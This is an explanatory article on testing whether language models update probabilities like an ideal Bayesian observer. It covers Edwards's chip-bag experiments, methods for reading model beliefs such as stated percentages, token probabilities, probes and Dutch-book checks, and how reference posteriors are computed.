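# Comparing Language Models' Belief Updates with an Ideal Bayesian Observer

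## Bayes' rule and the ideal observer

Large language models often have to work with information that comes in pieces. A patient mentions one symptom and then another, or a customer turns down a cheap flight with two stops and takes a more expensive direct one. Each piece should make some possibilities more likely and others less likely. Bayes' rule, named after the English clergyman Thomas Bayes, whose essay on it appeared in 1763, gives the size of each change. An ideal Bayesian observer is a hypothetical reasoner that applies this rule without error. When researchers know the process that produces the evidence, they can compute the probabilities this observer would hold after each piece and compare them with the probabilities a language model gives. Psychologists compared people with the ideal observer in the 1960s, and computer scientists now compare language models with it in much the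 same way.

### Two bags of chips

An experimenter has two bags of poker chips. Bag A is 70% red chips and 30% blue, and bag B is 30% red and 70% blue. The experimenter tosses a fair coin to pick a bag, keeps the result secret, and draws chips from that bag one at a time, putting each chip back before drawing the next. The task is to infer from the draws which bag was picked.

There are two *hypotheses*, "the bag is A" and "the bag is B". The *prior* is the probability of each hypothesis before any chip has come out, here 0.5 because of the coin. The *likelihood* is the probability of an observation if a given hypothesis is true, so a red chip has a likelihood of 0.7 under A and 0.3 under B. The *posterior* is the probability of a hypothesis once the observation is in. To get it, Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior by its likelihood and then divides by the total, so that the results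 sum to 1. After one red chip:

$$P(A \mid \text{red}) = \frac{0.7 \times 0.5}{0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.5} = 0.70$$

For the second chip, 0.70 becomes the prior and the calculation is the same. This shortcut depends on the experimenter putting each chip back, so that for a given bag, earlier draws don't affect the next one. When observations do depend on each other, the likelihood must account for it. For example, if a patient describes the same pain twice in different words, the two descriptions should not be counted as independent symptoms.

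The arithmetic is easier with odds. The odds of A are its probability divided by the probability of B, and each observation multiplies them by the *likelihood ratio*, which is 7/3 for a red chip and 3/7 for a blue one. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. On this *log odds* scale, 0 means that the two bags are equally likely, each red chip adds ln(7/3) = 0.847, and each blue chip subtracts 0.847. Suppose the bag is A, and the draws are red, red, blue, red.

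| Chip drawn | Change in log odds | Log odds of A | Posterior for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | | 0 | 0.50 |
| red | +0.847 | 0.847 | 0.70 |
| red | +0.847 | 1.695 | 0.845 |
| blue | −0.847 | 0.847 | 0.70 |
| red | +0.847 | 1.695 | 0.845 |

The probability depends only on how many more red chips than blue have been drawn, whatever the order. Each red chip adds the same amount to the log odds, but the first raises the probability by 0.20 and the second by only 0.145. A third would raise it less still, from 0.845 to 0.927. So a model whose probability moves less and less as evidence accumulates may be updating correctly, and one has to look at the log odds to find out.

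The blue chip correctly lowers the probability of the true bag from 0.845 to 0.70. Three in ten chips from bag A are blue, so some draws from it will be misleading. Francetich and Kreps (2014), in *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average*, give an example in which a drop is more likely than a rise. Alice thinks there is a 10% chance that her die is loaded so that fives come up one time in five instead of one in six. If it is loaded, there is an 80% chance that a single throw shows something other than a five and lowers her probability of the truth to 0.0964. But her average posterior, over all the throws that a loaded die might produce, is 0.10064, slightly above her prior. They prove that the expected posterior of the true hypothesis never falls below its prior. With the bags, one draw from A raises the average probability of A from 0.50 to 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58.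 A single drop in a model's belief in the right answer is therefore not a sign of a fault.

### Conservatism in people

The bags come from the laboratory of the psychologist Ward Edwards at the University of Michigan. *Human Processing of Equivocal Information* (Edwards, 1965) reports an experiment in which five undergraduates each watched 24 sequences of 20 draws from bags with a 70:30 or a 60:40 mix. After every chip, they gave a probability for each type of bag. They knew the exact proportions and the prior. When Bayes' rule gave a probability above 0.999, they answered between 0.80 and 0.90.

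The experimenters then converted each answer to log odds and subtracted the prior log odds to find the likelihood ratio that the student had in effect used. Four of the five students were very consistent. Their answers for the 70:30 bags were close to what Bayes' rule would give for bags with a mix between 50:50 and 56:44. Someone who treats the bags as 55:45 adds only 0.20 to the log odds for each red chip, and after red, red, blue, red arrives at a probability of 0.60 instead of 0.845.

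In *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, Phillips and Edwards (1966) used the term conservatism for people's tendency to revise their probabilities by less than Bayes' rule prescribes. Across three experiments, the degree of conservatism did not depend on the prior and stayed constant as data accumulated. In a later overview, *Conservatism in human information processing*, Edwards estimated that people need two to five observations to revise their probabilities as much as Bayes' rule prescribes for one.

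It is less clear how much of this is a failure of updating, because the results depended on how people gave their answers. In another of the Michigan experiments, with 15 students and 70:30 bags, those who expressed a probability by dividing 100 washers between two pegs behaved as if the mix were 55:45. Those who set a pointer on a logarithmic scale of odds behaved as if it were 57:43. The difference was small, and the second group was still far too cautious. Du Charme (1969), in *A Response Bias Explanation of Conservative Human Inference*, went further and attributed the excess caution to how people report their beliefs. The same doubt applies to any number that a language model states.

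People do not always update too little. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, showed 500 participants a card from one of two decks and varied how lopsided the decks were. Almost everyone updated in the right direction. When the more common suit made up at least two thirds of a deck, they updated too little, as the Michigan students had. When it made up less than three fifths, they updated too much, and with very weak signals they treated a card as if it were twice as strong as it was. Augenblick and colleagues propose that people can tell which way a signal points but are unsure how strong it is, so they shift their estimate of its strength towards a middling value. Edwards's group had already noticed that people gave exaggerated answers when the evidence was nearly worthless. Conservatism is therefore mostly a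 finding about strong evidence, such as draws from the 70:30 bags.

### What the oracle has, and what it lacks

In work on language models, the ideal observer is usually called the *oracle*. It computes the *reference posterior*, the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives for a stated prior, a stated model of the evidence and the evidence seen so far. In the bag game, the oracle is given the mix of chips in each bag, the fact that a fair coin flip decided which bag was used, and the chips drawn so far, but not which bag it was.

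An oracle, in the sense of an ideal Bayesian observer, is often wrong when it has little evidence. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, built one for a flight-booking task in which an assistant must infer a simulated user's preferences from the flights the user picks. It starts by treating 624 possible sets of preferences as equally likely and applies Bayes' rule after each choice. When tested on new sets of three flights, it picked the user's favourite 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. A single choice did not give enough information to do better. Qiu and colleagues use the word "oracle" for a different assistant, which knows the user's preferences from the start and always recommends the right flight. A better name for that assistant is *answer-knowing teacher*, since it has nothing to infer.

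If the experimenter played the bag game many thousands of times, tossing the coin afresh each time, the bag would be A in about 84.5% of the games that went red, red, blue, red, and B in the rest. Someone who has seen only the chips can't tell these games apart, so they can do no better across them than to answer 0.845. The oracle is therefore a ceiling on average performance, but it is easy to beat in a single game. For example, an updater that always answers "A" beats the oracle whenever the coin selects A.

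Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, describe a more plausible rival, a model that puts nearly all its probability on one hypothesis after a single experiment. If that hypothesis is true, the model beats the oracle on that run. Over many runs, however, it will sometimes rule out the true hypothesis, and they expect the oracle to do better overall. For example, a model might assign 0.99 to whichever bag matches the colour of the first chip and never update again. Its *truth probability*, the probability it gives to the correct bag, averages about 0.70. The oracle's averages 0.58 after one chip, 0.69 after three and 0.72 after four, so the oracle needs four chips to overtake this model.

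Average truth probability is a misleading score because it can reward exaggeration. For example, an updater could count the chips as accurately as the oracle but answer 0.99 for whichever bag is ahead and 0.5 for a tie. After four chips, its truth probability averages 0.78, which is higher than the oracle's. Averaging the logarithm of the truth probability fixes this by penalizing confident misses heavily. The oracle then scores −0.43 and the exaggerator −0.58, and no updater with the same information can beat the oracle. The oracle's best guess is also right at least as often as any other updater's. Phillips and Edwards found a similar problem with people. When they paid participants in proportion to the probability they had given the correct answer, a scheme they themselves called formally inappropriate, the answers came closer to Bayes' rule overall, but many were more extreme than the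 rule justified.

The ceiling also depends on the oracle's prior and likelihoods matching how the evidence was generated, and on the model under test having the same information as the oracle. The second condition fails by design in *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests modelled on the bag task. Language models must infer what type of film-goer produced a series of ratings. They get each type's average rating for every film, while the Bayesian reference uses the full spread of ratings. Samanta and colleagues therefore treat the reference as an upper bound and expect some gap even from a model that reasons well.

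### Calibration is a different test

A forecaster is *calibrated* if events to which it gives a probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time. Researchers can check this against outcomes without knowing how the forecaster reached its numbers. Filbry and colleagues call calibration "an external and orthogonal criterion". In the example of the bags, a forecaster can follow Bayes' rule or be calibrated without doing both.

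An updater that applies Bayes' rule to the first chip and ignores the rest is perfectly calibrated. It assigns A a probability of 0.70 if the first chip is red and 0.30 if it is blue, and never changes this probability. The bag is A in exactly 70% of the games in which it gives 0.70. But because it ignores three of the four chips, it gives 0.70 where the evidence supports 0.845.

Suppose an observer starts out 90% sure of A, although the coin is fair. It handles each chip correctly, adding or subtracting 0.847 in log odds. After the first red chip, its probability for A is 0.955, but bag A turns up in only 70% of such games. After all four chips, its probability is 0.98. Its calibration is poor entirely because of its prior, so a fair test of updating has to fix the prior, or at least find out what it was.

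### When the agent asks the questions

So far the experimenter has chosen what the observer sees. But a doctor chooses which questions to ask, and so does a language model acting as an *agent*, a system that takes actions and uses what comes back. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) splits such an agent's work into two parts. At each turn, the agent first does *evidence gathering*, which the paper calls action selection, by choosing an action based on its current belief. It then does *belief tracking* by combining that belief with the resulting observation to form a new belief.

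An agent's questions and its belief tracking can each go wrong without the other. In one of Zou and colleagues' tasks, the agent has to learn how much a user cares about various attributes by asking which of two items the user prefers, judged on a few attributes at a time. If one item is better on all of those attributes, every user gives the same answer and the agent learns nothing, however well it reasons. In another task, the agent questions a simulated patient. Zou and colleagues score its questions by how many new clinical facts they bring out, and its belief tracking by whether the right diagnosis increases its lead over the strongest alternative.

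An agent that chooses uninformative evidence can end up with almost the same belief as one that updates too little on informative evidence. Suppose every chip in the bag game has a number on its back, with the same distribution of numbers in both bags, and the agent can look at either the colour or the number of each chip. An agent that looks at four numbers gets four observations with a likelihood ratio of 1, and correctly stays at 0.50. A second agent looks at the colours, sees red, red, blue, red, and treats the bags as if they were 51:49, so it ends up at 0.52. Filbry and colleagues separate the two failures by running one oracle on the evidence that the model collected and another that picks its own experiments.

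Scoring only the final answer is even less informative, because it records only whether the model's last belief favoured the right hypothesis. A lucky guess, a belief that stopped changing after the first chip and a correct calculation all earn the same credit. Telling them apart requires the model's probability after every piece of evidence, which Samanta and colleagues collect.

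## Reading a probability out of a language model

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into next-token probabilities that sum to 1. But comparing the model with the oracle requires the probability of a hypothesis, such as "the bag is A". A *readout* is any procedure that derives such a probability from a model's words, token probabilities, internal activity or choices. Researchers use several readouts, which often give different probabilities for the same model.

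### Stated percentages

The simplest method is to ask the model for a number. Filbry and colleagues, for instance, ask for "exactly one decimal number between 0 and 1". This works even when the company offering the model doesn't provide its token probabilities, and the model can reason at length before it answers.

Stated probabilities are coarse, however. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, 960 yes-or-no questions about how to label short texts. It gave only eight different probabilities, and 70% of its answers were either 0.05 or 0.95. In the bag game, the correct probability of A is 0.927 when red leads by three chips and 0.967 when it leads by four. A model that answers 0.95 in both cases seems to ignore the fourth chip, even if its token probabilities change. One way around this is to look at the token probability of every whole percentage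 from 0 to 100, as *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) does. The average weighted by those probabilities can change even when the most likely answer stays at 95%.

Stated confidence also tends to be too high. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 30 models to rate their confidence in their own answers from 0 to 10. On average, stated confidence differed from accuracy by 0.19 in base models, which have only learned to predict text, and by 0.29 in models further trained to follow instructions. Remarks in the prompt that expressed an attitude, such as praise or criticism, raised the ratings without bringing them closer to the models' token probabilities.

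### Probabilities of answer options

A researcher can also pose a multiple-choice question and read the probabilities of the tokens "A", "B" and so on where the answer should come. This gives a full, fine-grained distribution over the hypotheses. Samanta and colleagues read beliefs this way.

Some of the probability usually goes to tokens that are not among the options. Researchers discard it and rescale the rest to sum to 1, which is harmless if the discarded share is small. In *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models*, Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues measured this share for ten models that had to complete a sentence with an outcome. It was about 2% or less on questions about dice. But it was 25% for Mistral Small 24B on questions about medical diagnoses, because the model tended to put the diagnosis in bold and so began with asterisks.

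Models may also give an option a higher probability because of its position in the list. Suppose that, without this effect, a model would give flu 0.50, a cold 0.30 and an allergy 0.20, but that the option at A gains 0.10, the one at B loses 0.02 and the one at C loses 0.08. Samanta and colleagues address this by asking the question three times and rotating the options by one place each time.

| Options at A, B, C | Flu | Cold | Allergy |
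|---|---|---|---|
| flu, cold, allergy | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| allergy, flu, cold | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| cold, allergy, flu | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Each diagnosis appears in each position once, so the bias changes its probability by +0.10, −0.02 and −0.08. These changes must sum to zero because the three probabilities sum to 1 with or without the bias. With five options, this method takes five questions, whereas trying every order would take 120.

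The proof assumes that a position adds or subtracts the same amount for every option. That can't be true near zero, since a probability of 0.05 can't fall by 0.08. Position might instead multiply the odds. Suppose there are two options, the first should get a probability of 0.90, or odds of 9 to 1, and position A triples the odds of the option listed there. The model then gives the first option 0.964 when it is at A and 0.75 when it is at B. The average is 0.857, or odds of only 6 to 1, so averaging over the rotation replaces the position bias with what looks like conservatism. Averaging the log odds instead of the probabilities would recover the odds of 9 to 1.

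The probability a model assigns to a token also depends on the text that the token completes. Mondal and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B the rates of burnout, anxiety and depression among hospital staff inside and outside surgical wards, together with the share of staff who work in those wards. Based on these figures, Sam, a staff member whose ward was not specified, has a 14.6% chance of burnout and a 10.5% chance of anxiety. In a multiple-choice question about Sam's probability of anxiety, the model assigned 99.96% probability to the correct answer, 11%. But when completing a sentence about what Sam was *most likely* to suffer from, it assigned 99.08% to "anxiety", although burnout was more likely.

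Mondal and colleagues take this as evidence that the model can answer questions about probabilities without using them when it writes. The model did get the most likely diagnosis wrong. But the 99.08% is not its probability that Sam has anxiety, since even a perfect reasoner would complete that sentence with near certainty, though with "burnout" instead. Completing the sentence was also harder than answering the question, because it required comparing several weighted averages instead of calculating one.

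### The next coin flip

For a coin of unknown bias, the hypotheses are all the possible chances of heads, from 0 to 1. Samanta and colleagues don't ask about these directly. They ask the model to predict the next flip and take the probability of "heads" as its estimate. If $\theta$ is the coin's chance of heads and $p(\theta)$ the belief about it, the probability that the next flip comes up heads is

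$$P(\text{heads}) = \int_0^1 \theta \, p(\theta) \, d\theta ,$$

which is the mean of the belief. Its spread does not enter.

Samanta and colleagues have only the model's next-flip probability, so they compare it with the mean of the reference posterior and leave out the rest of the distribution. Very different beliefs can give the same next-flip probability. Someone who has seen no flips and considers every bias equally likely gives heads a probability of 0.5. Someone who started from the same belief and has seen 50 heads and 50 tails also gives 0.5, but is almost certain that the coin is close to fair. The standard deviation of the first person's belief is 0.29, and that of the second is 0.05. One more head would raise the first person's probability to 0.667 and the second person's to only 0.505. Asking for the probability of two heads in a row would distinguish them without another flip,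 because the first person would give 0.333 and the second 0.252.

Asking for a prediction has another problem. Someone who believes a coin lands heads 60% of the time and wants to be right as often as possible should predict heads every time. A model that does this puts nearly all its probability on "heads" and seems to have over-updated, even if its belief is exactly right. Asking which bag the chips come from has the same problem. Asking how likely each bag is avoids it, but the answer is then a stated percentage again.

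Mondal and colleagues found another source of error in predictions of this kind. Llama 3.3 70B spread its probability almost evenly over the six faces of a fair die, but when the text mentioned the result of an earlier roll, the probabilities shifted heavily towards repeating that result or avoiding it. With a coin of unknown bias, earlier flips should change the prediction, so this error is hard to distinguish from an update on the evidence.

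### Repeated samples

Instead of reading token probabilities, one can ask the model the same question many times, sample its answers at random, and count them. If it names bag A in 14 of 20 runs, the estimated probability of bag A is 0.70. Counting also works for open-ended answers if one can tell which ones agree. Zhang and colleagues drew five answers to each question, used a second model to group them by meaning, and measured uncertainty from how the probability was spread over the groups.

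Estimating a probability by counting answers requires many runs. With 20 runs and a true frequency of 0.70, the standard error is about 0.10, too large to distinguish 0.70 from the 0.845 that a second red chip would justify. Reducing the standard error to 0.02 takes more than 500 runs after every chip.

The count also depends on the *temperature*, a setting that divides the logits before softmax. At a temperature of 1, an answer token with a probability of 0.70 comes up 70% of the time. At 0.7, with two possible answers, it comes up 77% of the time, and near 0 it comes up every time. Counting at a temperature of 1 is only a slower way to measure the answer's probability, so a model that always makes its best guess looks just as overconfident by this method.

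### Probes on internal activations

The readouts so far use the language model's output. A *probe* is a small statistical model that instead predicts something from the language model's *activations*, the long lists of numbers it computes between input and output. For the bag game, a researcher would record the activations after each chip in many games, train the probe to predict which bag was in use, and treat the probe's output as the language model's belief.

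Some evidence suggests that activations hold more information than the other readouts capture. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the correlation between stated confidence and the token probability of the same answer averaged only 0.135 across models and tasks. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, measured both for trivia questions, then asked the questions again with an option to decline. Each measure helped predict which questions a model would decline, even after accounting for the other. Based on the activations just before the answer, they concluded that both measures capture only part of the information in the model's internal state.

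But a probe can do part of the inference itself. If the activations record how many more red chips than blue have come out, a probe trained on the right answers will learn to turn that difference into a good probability for bag A. The probe would then be applying Bayes' rule, even if the model never does. One check is to change the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Kumaran and colleagues did this in Gemma 3 27B by adding a pattern that separates confident from unconfident answers. The model declined 66.5% of questions when they pushed hardest towards low confidence and 7.0% when they pushed hardest towards high confidence. The pattern therefore affects the model's behaviour, which a probe's accuracy alone could not have shown.

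### Beliefs inferred from choices

A model's choices can reveal its beliefs if the stakes are known. Kumaran and colleagues told models to answer a question only if their confidence was above a threshold, which they varied from 0 to 100% in steps of ten. A model that answers at 60% and declines at 70% behaves as if its confidence is between those values. This inference depends on the model following the instruction. Gemma 3 27B almost never declined at thresholds below 80% with the wording that worked for GPT-4o, and Kumaran and colleagues had to try 20 paraphrases to find a better one.

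If a model isn't told how confident it must be to answer, its choice to answer or decline depends on both its confidence and its caution about mistakes. Kumaran and colleagues let GPT-4o decline without giving it a threshold, and it declined half the time when its confidence was about 77%. A model that declines at that level might be unsure of its answer or might just put a heavy penalty on mistakes.

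*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to compare a model's stated beliefs with its choices without knowing the stakes. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% probability of heart disease, but diagnoses only 20 of them with it. If the 30% reflected all the information the model had, the disease should be about as common among those 20 as among the other 80. If 10 of the 20 (50%) and 20 of the other 80 (25%) have the disease, the choices contain information that the stated probability left out.

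Yamin and colleagues ran this test on four kinds of case: structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children, and crying in children. In one conversation the model gave a probability, and in a separate one it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or deferred. They predicted whether each patient had the condition, first from the stated probability alone and then from the probability and the choice together. The table gives the average reduction in squared error from adding the choice.

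| Model | Reduction in error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 6.1 to 24.3 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | −1.2 to 13.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | −4.8 to 15.1 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 1.3 to 8.5 |

A separate statistical test detected missing information in all 16 combinations of model and condition. The discrepancies are small on average for the strongest models, as Yamin and colleagues say, but for heart disease the reduction was 10% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 22% for DeepSeek R1.

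This does not necessarily mean that a model holds a better belief than the one it reports. Stated probabilities are coarse and vary between requests, so a choice made in a separate conversation is in effect a second noisy measurement, and two noisy measurements usually predict better than one. Either way, some of the distance between a stated probability and the oracle's posterior comes from how the model reports its belief.

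### Dutch books

A set of numbers can also fail to be a belief in a more basic way, by breaking the rules of probability. Suppose a model gives 0.6 to bag A and 0.5 to bag B. A bettor who treated these as fair prices would pay 0.60 for a ticket worth 1 if the bag is A and 0.50 for a ticket worth 1 if it is B. Exactly one ticket wins, so the bettor would pay 1.10 for the pair, collect 1, and lose 0.10 whichever bag it is. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a *Dutch book*. If the two probabilities summed to 0.9, a bookmaker could buy both tickets from the bettor for 0.90 and collect 1.

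In general, let $q_j$ be the stated probability of event $H_j$ and $s_j$ the number of tickets the model buys on it, negative if it sells. When the truth turns out to be $\theta$, the model's total gain is

$$\Pi(\theta) = \sum_j s_j \left( 1_{\{\theta \in H_j\}} - q_j \right),$$

where $1_{\{\theta \in H_j\}}$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 otherwise. There is a Dutch book if some choice of $s_j$ makes the gain negative for every possible $\theta$. This is possible exactly when the stated probabilities break one of the basic rules.

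Filbry and colleagues looked for Dutch books in 30 forecasting scenarios, ten for each of three rules. The probabilities of an event and its negation must sum to 1. An event that includes another must be at least as likely as the other, so Russia can't be more likely to control at least 75% of the Donbass than at least 70%. Two descriptions of the same event must get the same probability. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 35% probability that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026 and an 88% probability that it would do neither. It gave a 60% probability that Russia would hold at least 70% of the Donbass at the end of October 2026 and an 80% probability that it would hold at least 75%.

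When each question was asked in a separate conversation, the models broke the rules in more than half the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When the questions were asked one after another in the same conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Gemma 4 31B broke a rule in one scenario out of 30. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules but do not keep the same set of beliefs across conversations. The researchers then treat probabilities from a single conversation as a proper distribution when they study updating.

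The high rate for separate conversations is partly due to strict counting. The test records any violation, however small, so probabilities of 0.30 for an event and 0.69 for its negation would count, and sampling the models' answers at a temperature of 0.7 can produce differences that small. Also, one pair of supposedly identical questions asks whether courts will "block" a set of postal voting restrictions and whether they will "strike down" the restrictions, but a court can block restrictions without striking them down.

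Li and colleagues measured the size of such violations with 480 pairs of questions, asking Qwen3.8-27B in separate requests whether a label applied and whether it did not. The sum of the two stated probabilities differed from 1 by 0.122 on average, but by more than 0.1 in only 12% of pairs. For the token probabilities of "yes", the average difference was 0.293, and in 196 pairs they favoured "no" to both questions. On average, the stated probabilities summed to slightly more than 1 and the token probabilities to much less than 1. Depending on the readout, the same model could therefore look too ready to accept claims or too ready to reject them.

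### Asking after every piece of evidence

To follow a belief over many turns, a researcher has to ask for it repeatedly, and an earlier answer can affect a later one. The Dutch book test is evidence of this, since its two conditions differed only in whether the model could see its earlier answers. A model that can see it gave 35% for a blockade can get 65% for no blockade by subtraction. In the bag game, a model that has written 0.70 might adjust that number or repeat it without reconsidering the chips. Models also seem to treat their own answers differently from other people's. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* tests this by presenting the same answer once as the model's own and once as the user's.

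The request for a confidence rating seems to matter less than the answer that remains in the context. When Zhang and colleagues removed the request, accuracy stayed the same, although the token probabilities of some base models shifted slightly. *Don't Ask* (2026) uses probes to study a similar effect on internal states related to emotion. It compares how far the probe's reading moves after a question about such a state with how far it moves after a neutral question, such as one about length. The same design would work for a belief about a bag.

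To keep a model's earlier answers from influencing later ones, researchers usually ask for the probability in a copy of the conversation that they then delete, or in a fresh prompt that contains all the evidence so far. Samanta and colleagues compared fresh prompts with a running conversation in which the model got one coin flip per turn. Small models gave visibly different estimates in the two formats, and the difference shrank in larger models. A fresh prompt may therefore not measure the belief the model would have had in conversation. If an agent writes down its probabilities every turn in normal use, they are part of how it updates and should stay in the conversation.

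### What "belief" has to mean

These readouts can be used without deciding whether a language model believes things in the way people do. Yamin and colleagues propose two requirements for behaviour alone. A stated probability should contain all the information about the hypothesis that the model uses in its choices, and the choices should shift as the probability changes. In their medical experiments, choices clearly shifted in the right direction with the stated probability in 9 of 16 combinations of model and medical condition, and clearly shifted in the wrong direction in one, Llama 4 Scout on fever. A model that meets both requirements can't be distinguished from some roughly rational decision-maker with that belief. Meeting them would not rule out deliberate misreporting, as Yamin and colleagues point out.

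Comparing the model with the oracle also requires a readout with the right scale, because the comparison concerns the *size* of each change. Suppose that the model acts on log odds of $L$ and the readout gives $a + bL$. A red chip that moves $L$ by 0.847 moves the readout by $0.847b$. A constant lean towards one answer, $a$, cancels out, but a stretched or compressed scale, $b$, does not. Changing from washers to a pointer made only a small difference to the scale for Ward Edwards's students, but the difference can be large for language models. Kumaran and colleagues found that GPT-4o's token probabilities best matched its accuracy on trivia questions after they divided its logits by 4.1. With two options, that turns a probability of 0.97 into 0.70, so a model that seemed to over-update might in fact under-update.

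Yamin and colleagues' tests can't determine which probability scale is right. Suppose there are only two hypotheses, and a model reports 0.6 whenever it acts on 0.9 and compresses its other probabilities in the same orderly way. It would pass both tests, because its reports would still carry the same information and still rise and fall with its choices. Detecting the compression requires choices whose known stakes set a probability threshold for acting, such as 60% or 70%.

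## Computing the ideal posterior and the distance to it

Researchers compare the model's readout with a reference posterior. For two bags of chips, this posterior can be computed in one line of arithmetic, but most tests use more complicated processes, for which researchers rely on formulas, full lists of hypotheses, step-by-step filters or random sampling. They also have to choose how to measure the distance between the two sets of probabilities, and that choice can determine which of two answers looks better.

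### Formulas and lists of hypotheses

For a coin of unknown bias there is an exact formula. Suppose every chance of heads $\theta$ from 0 to 1 is equally likely at first. A particular sequence of $n$ flips with $k$ heads has a likelihood of $\theta^k(1-\theta)^{n-k}$. The posterior is proportional to this likelihood, and the probability that the next flip comes up heads is the posterior's mean:

$$P(\text{heads}) = \frac{\int_0^1 \theta^{k+1}(1-\theta)^{n-k}\,d\theta}{\int_0^1 \theta^{k}(1-\theta)^{n-k}\,d\theta} = \frac{1+k}{2+n}$$

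After heads, heads, tails, heads, the formula gives 4/6, or 0.667, although 75% of the flips were heads. Samanta and colleagues use this formula for their coin task. The uniform prior has the same effect as having already seen one head and one tail. Many other priors are equivalent to having already seen $\alpha$ heads and $\beta$ tails, which changes the formula to $(\alpha+k)/(\alpha+\beta+n)$.

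If there are finitely many hypotheses, a program can go through them all, as in the bag game. Filbry and colleagues built *ProteinWorld*, a set of invented laboratory problems in which the hypotheses are proteins with made-up names. In the simple version, each experiment measures one attribute, which follows a different bell curve for each protein. In an example with four equally likely proteins, a result of −1.47 has a likelihood of 0.354 under one protein, 0.012 under another and almost zero under the other two. The posterior for the first protein is therefore 0.354/(0.354 + 0.012), or 0.967.

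The list of hypotheses can be very long. In *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, Ozelim and Zenil (2026) went through all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions for a tiny computer with only five kinds of instruction. In one of their tasks, a language model sees some inputs and outputs of a hidden program and has to predict its output for a new input. Each extra instruction halves a program's prior weight, and any program that gets an example wrong is ruled out. If only two programs remain, one with five instructions and one with seven, and they disagree about the new input, the shorter program has four times the weight, so its answer gets a probability of 0.8.

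### Filtering when the hidden state changes

So far the hidden fact has stayed the same. In a *hidden Markov model*, a hidden state changes at random between observations. For example, the experimenter might swap the bags with a probability of 0.1 after every draw. The oracle then has to allow for a swap before it uses each new chip. After one red chip, the probability of A is 0.70. Before the next draw it is 0.70 × 0.9 + 0.30 × 0.1 = 0.66, and a second red chip raises it to 0.819 instead of 0.845. In general, if $b_t(h)$ is the probability of state $h$ after observation $o_t$,

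$$b_t(h) \propto P(o_t \mid h) \sum_{h'} P(h \mid h')\, b_{t-1}(h').$$

This calculation, known as *filtering*, requires the exact probabilities the simulator uses for state changes and observations. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) used it as the oracle for 75 four-state hidden Markov models. They gave twelve small language models sequences of up to 4,096 observations and compared the language models' predictions of the next observation with the oracle's. The language models' predictions generally approached the oracle's as the sequences grew. Part of the early gap arose because the oracle had the true probabilities from the start, while the language models had to learn them from the sequence.

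### Estimating the posterior by sampling

In the hard version of *ProteinWorld*, a protein's attributes depend on one another in nonlinear ways, and the experiments measure combinations of them with noise. To find the likelihood of a result $y$ from experiment $\xi$ if the protein is $\theta$, one has to average over every set of attributes $a$ that the protein might have:

$$p(y \mid \theta, \xi) = \int p(y \mid a, \xi)\, p(a \mid \theta)\, da$$

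This integral has no exact formula. The *Monte Carlo* method estimates it by drawing many sets of attributes at random from the protein's distribution, computing the likelihood of the result for each set, and averaging the likelihoods. Bayes' rule then applies as usual.

The resulting oracle also has sampling error. In one example with four proteins, Filbry and colleagues' oracle gave the most probable protein 0.360, and a program that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote for the same problem gave it 0.372. They attribute the difference to sampling noise in both. But the model's program drew a million samples per protein, so its error should be far smaller than 0.012. If noise explains the difference, most of it comes from the oracle, and the model was closer than the oracle to the true posterior. Distances of this size therefore don't measure the model's error.

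Sampling also helps when there are too many hypotheses to work with. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (2025) uses a version of *Battleship*, a game of locating hidden ships, with about a billion possible boards. It samples boards from the prior and gives them equal weights. After each answer to a question, it multiplies each board's weight by $1-\varepsilon$ if the answer is correct for that board and by $\varepsilon$ if not, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. The small number $\varepsilon$ allows for wrong answers. If the true board is not in the sample, it gets a probability of zero.

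### What makes a comparison fair

A gap between model and oracle measures bad updating only if both had the same prior, the same evidence and the same knowledge of the process. Filbry and colleagues meet the first condition by stating the prior in the prompt. Suppose a model without such instructions treats most coins as nearly fair, as if it had already seen ten heads and ten tails. After heads, heads, tails, heads, it gives a probability of 13/24, or 0.542, that the next flip is heads. The model has followed Bayes' rule exactly, but it would look conservative compared with an oracle that starts from a uniform prior and gives 0.667.

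Ozelim and Zenil accept this ambiguity in their program test. They tell the models that one fixed program produced the examples, but not which computer it runs on or how the prior weights programs. The models answered up to 92% of questions correctly. Yet in 45 of the 46 configurations where the models' probabilities were available, those probabilities were further from the reference than a baseline that assigns equal probability to every possible next symbol. Ozelim and Zenil say that this cannot count as irrationality, because the gap reflects both how the models update and what they assume a "program" is. They call a test that discloses the full process a necessary control, but have not yet run one. Their reference is also optimal only for programs drawn at random from its prior, whereas they selected the test programs for difficulty and output length.

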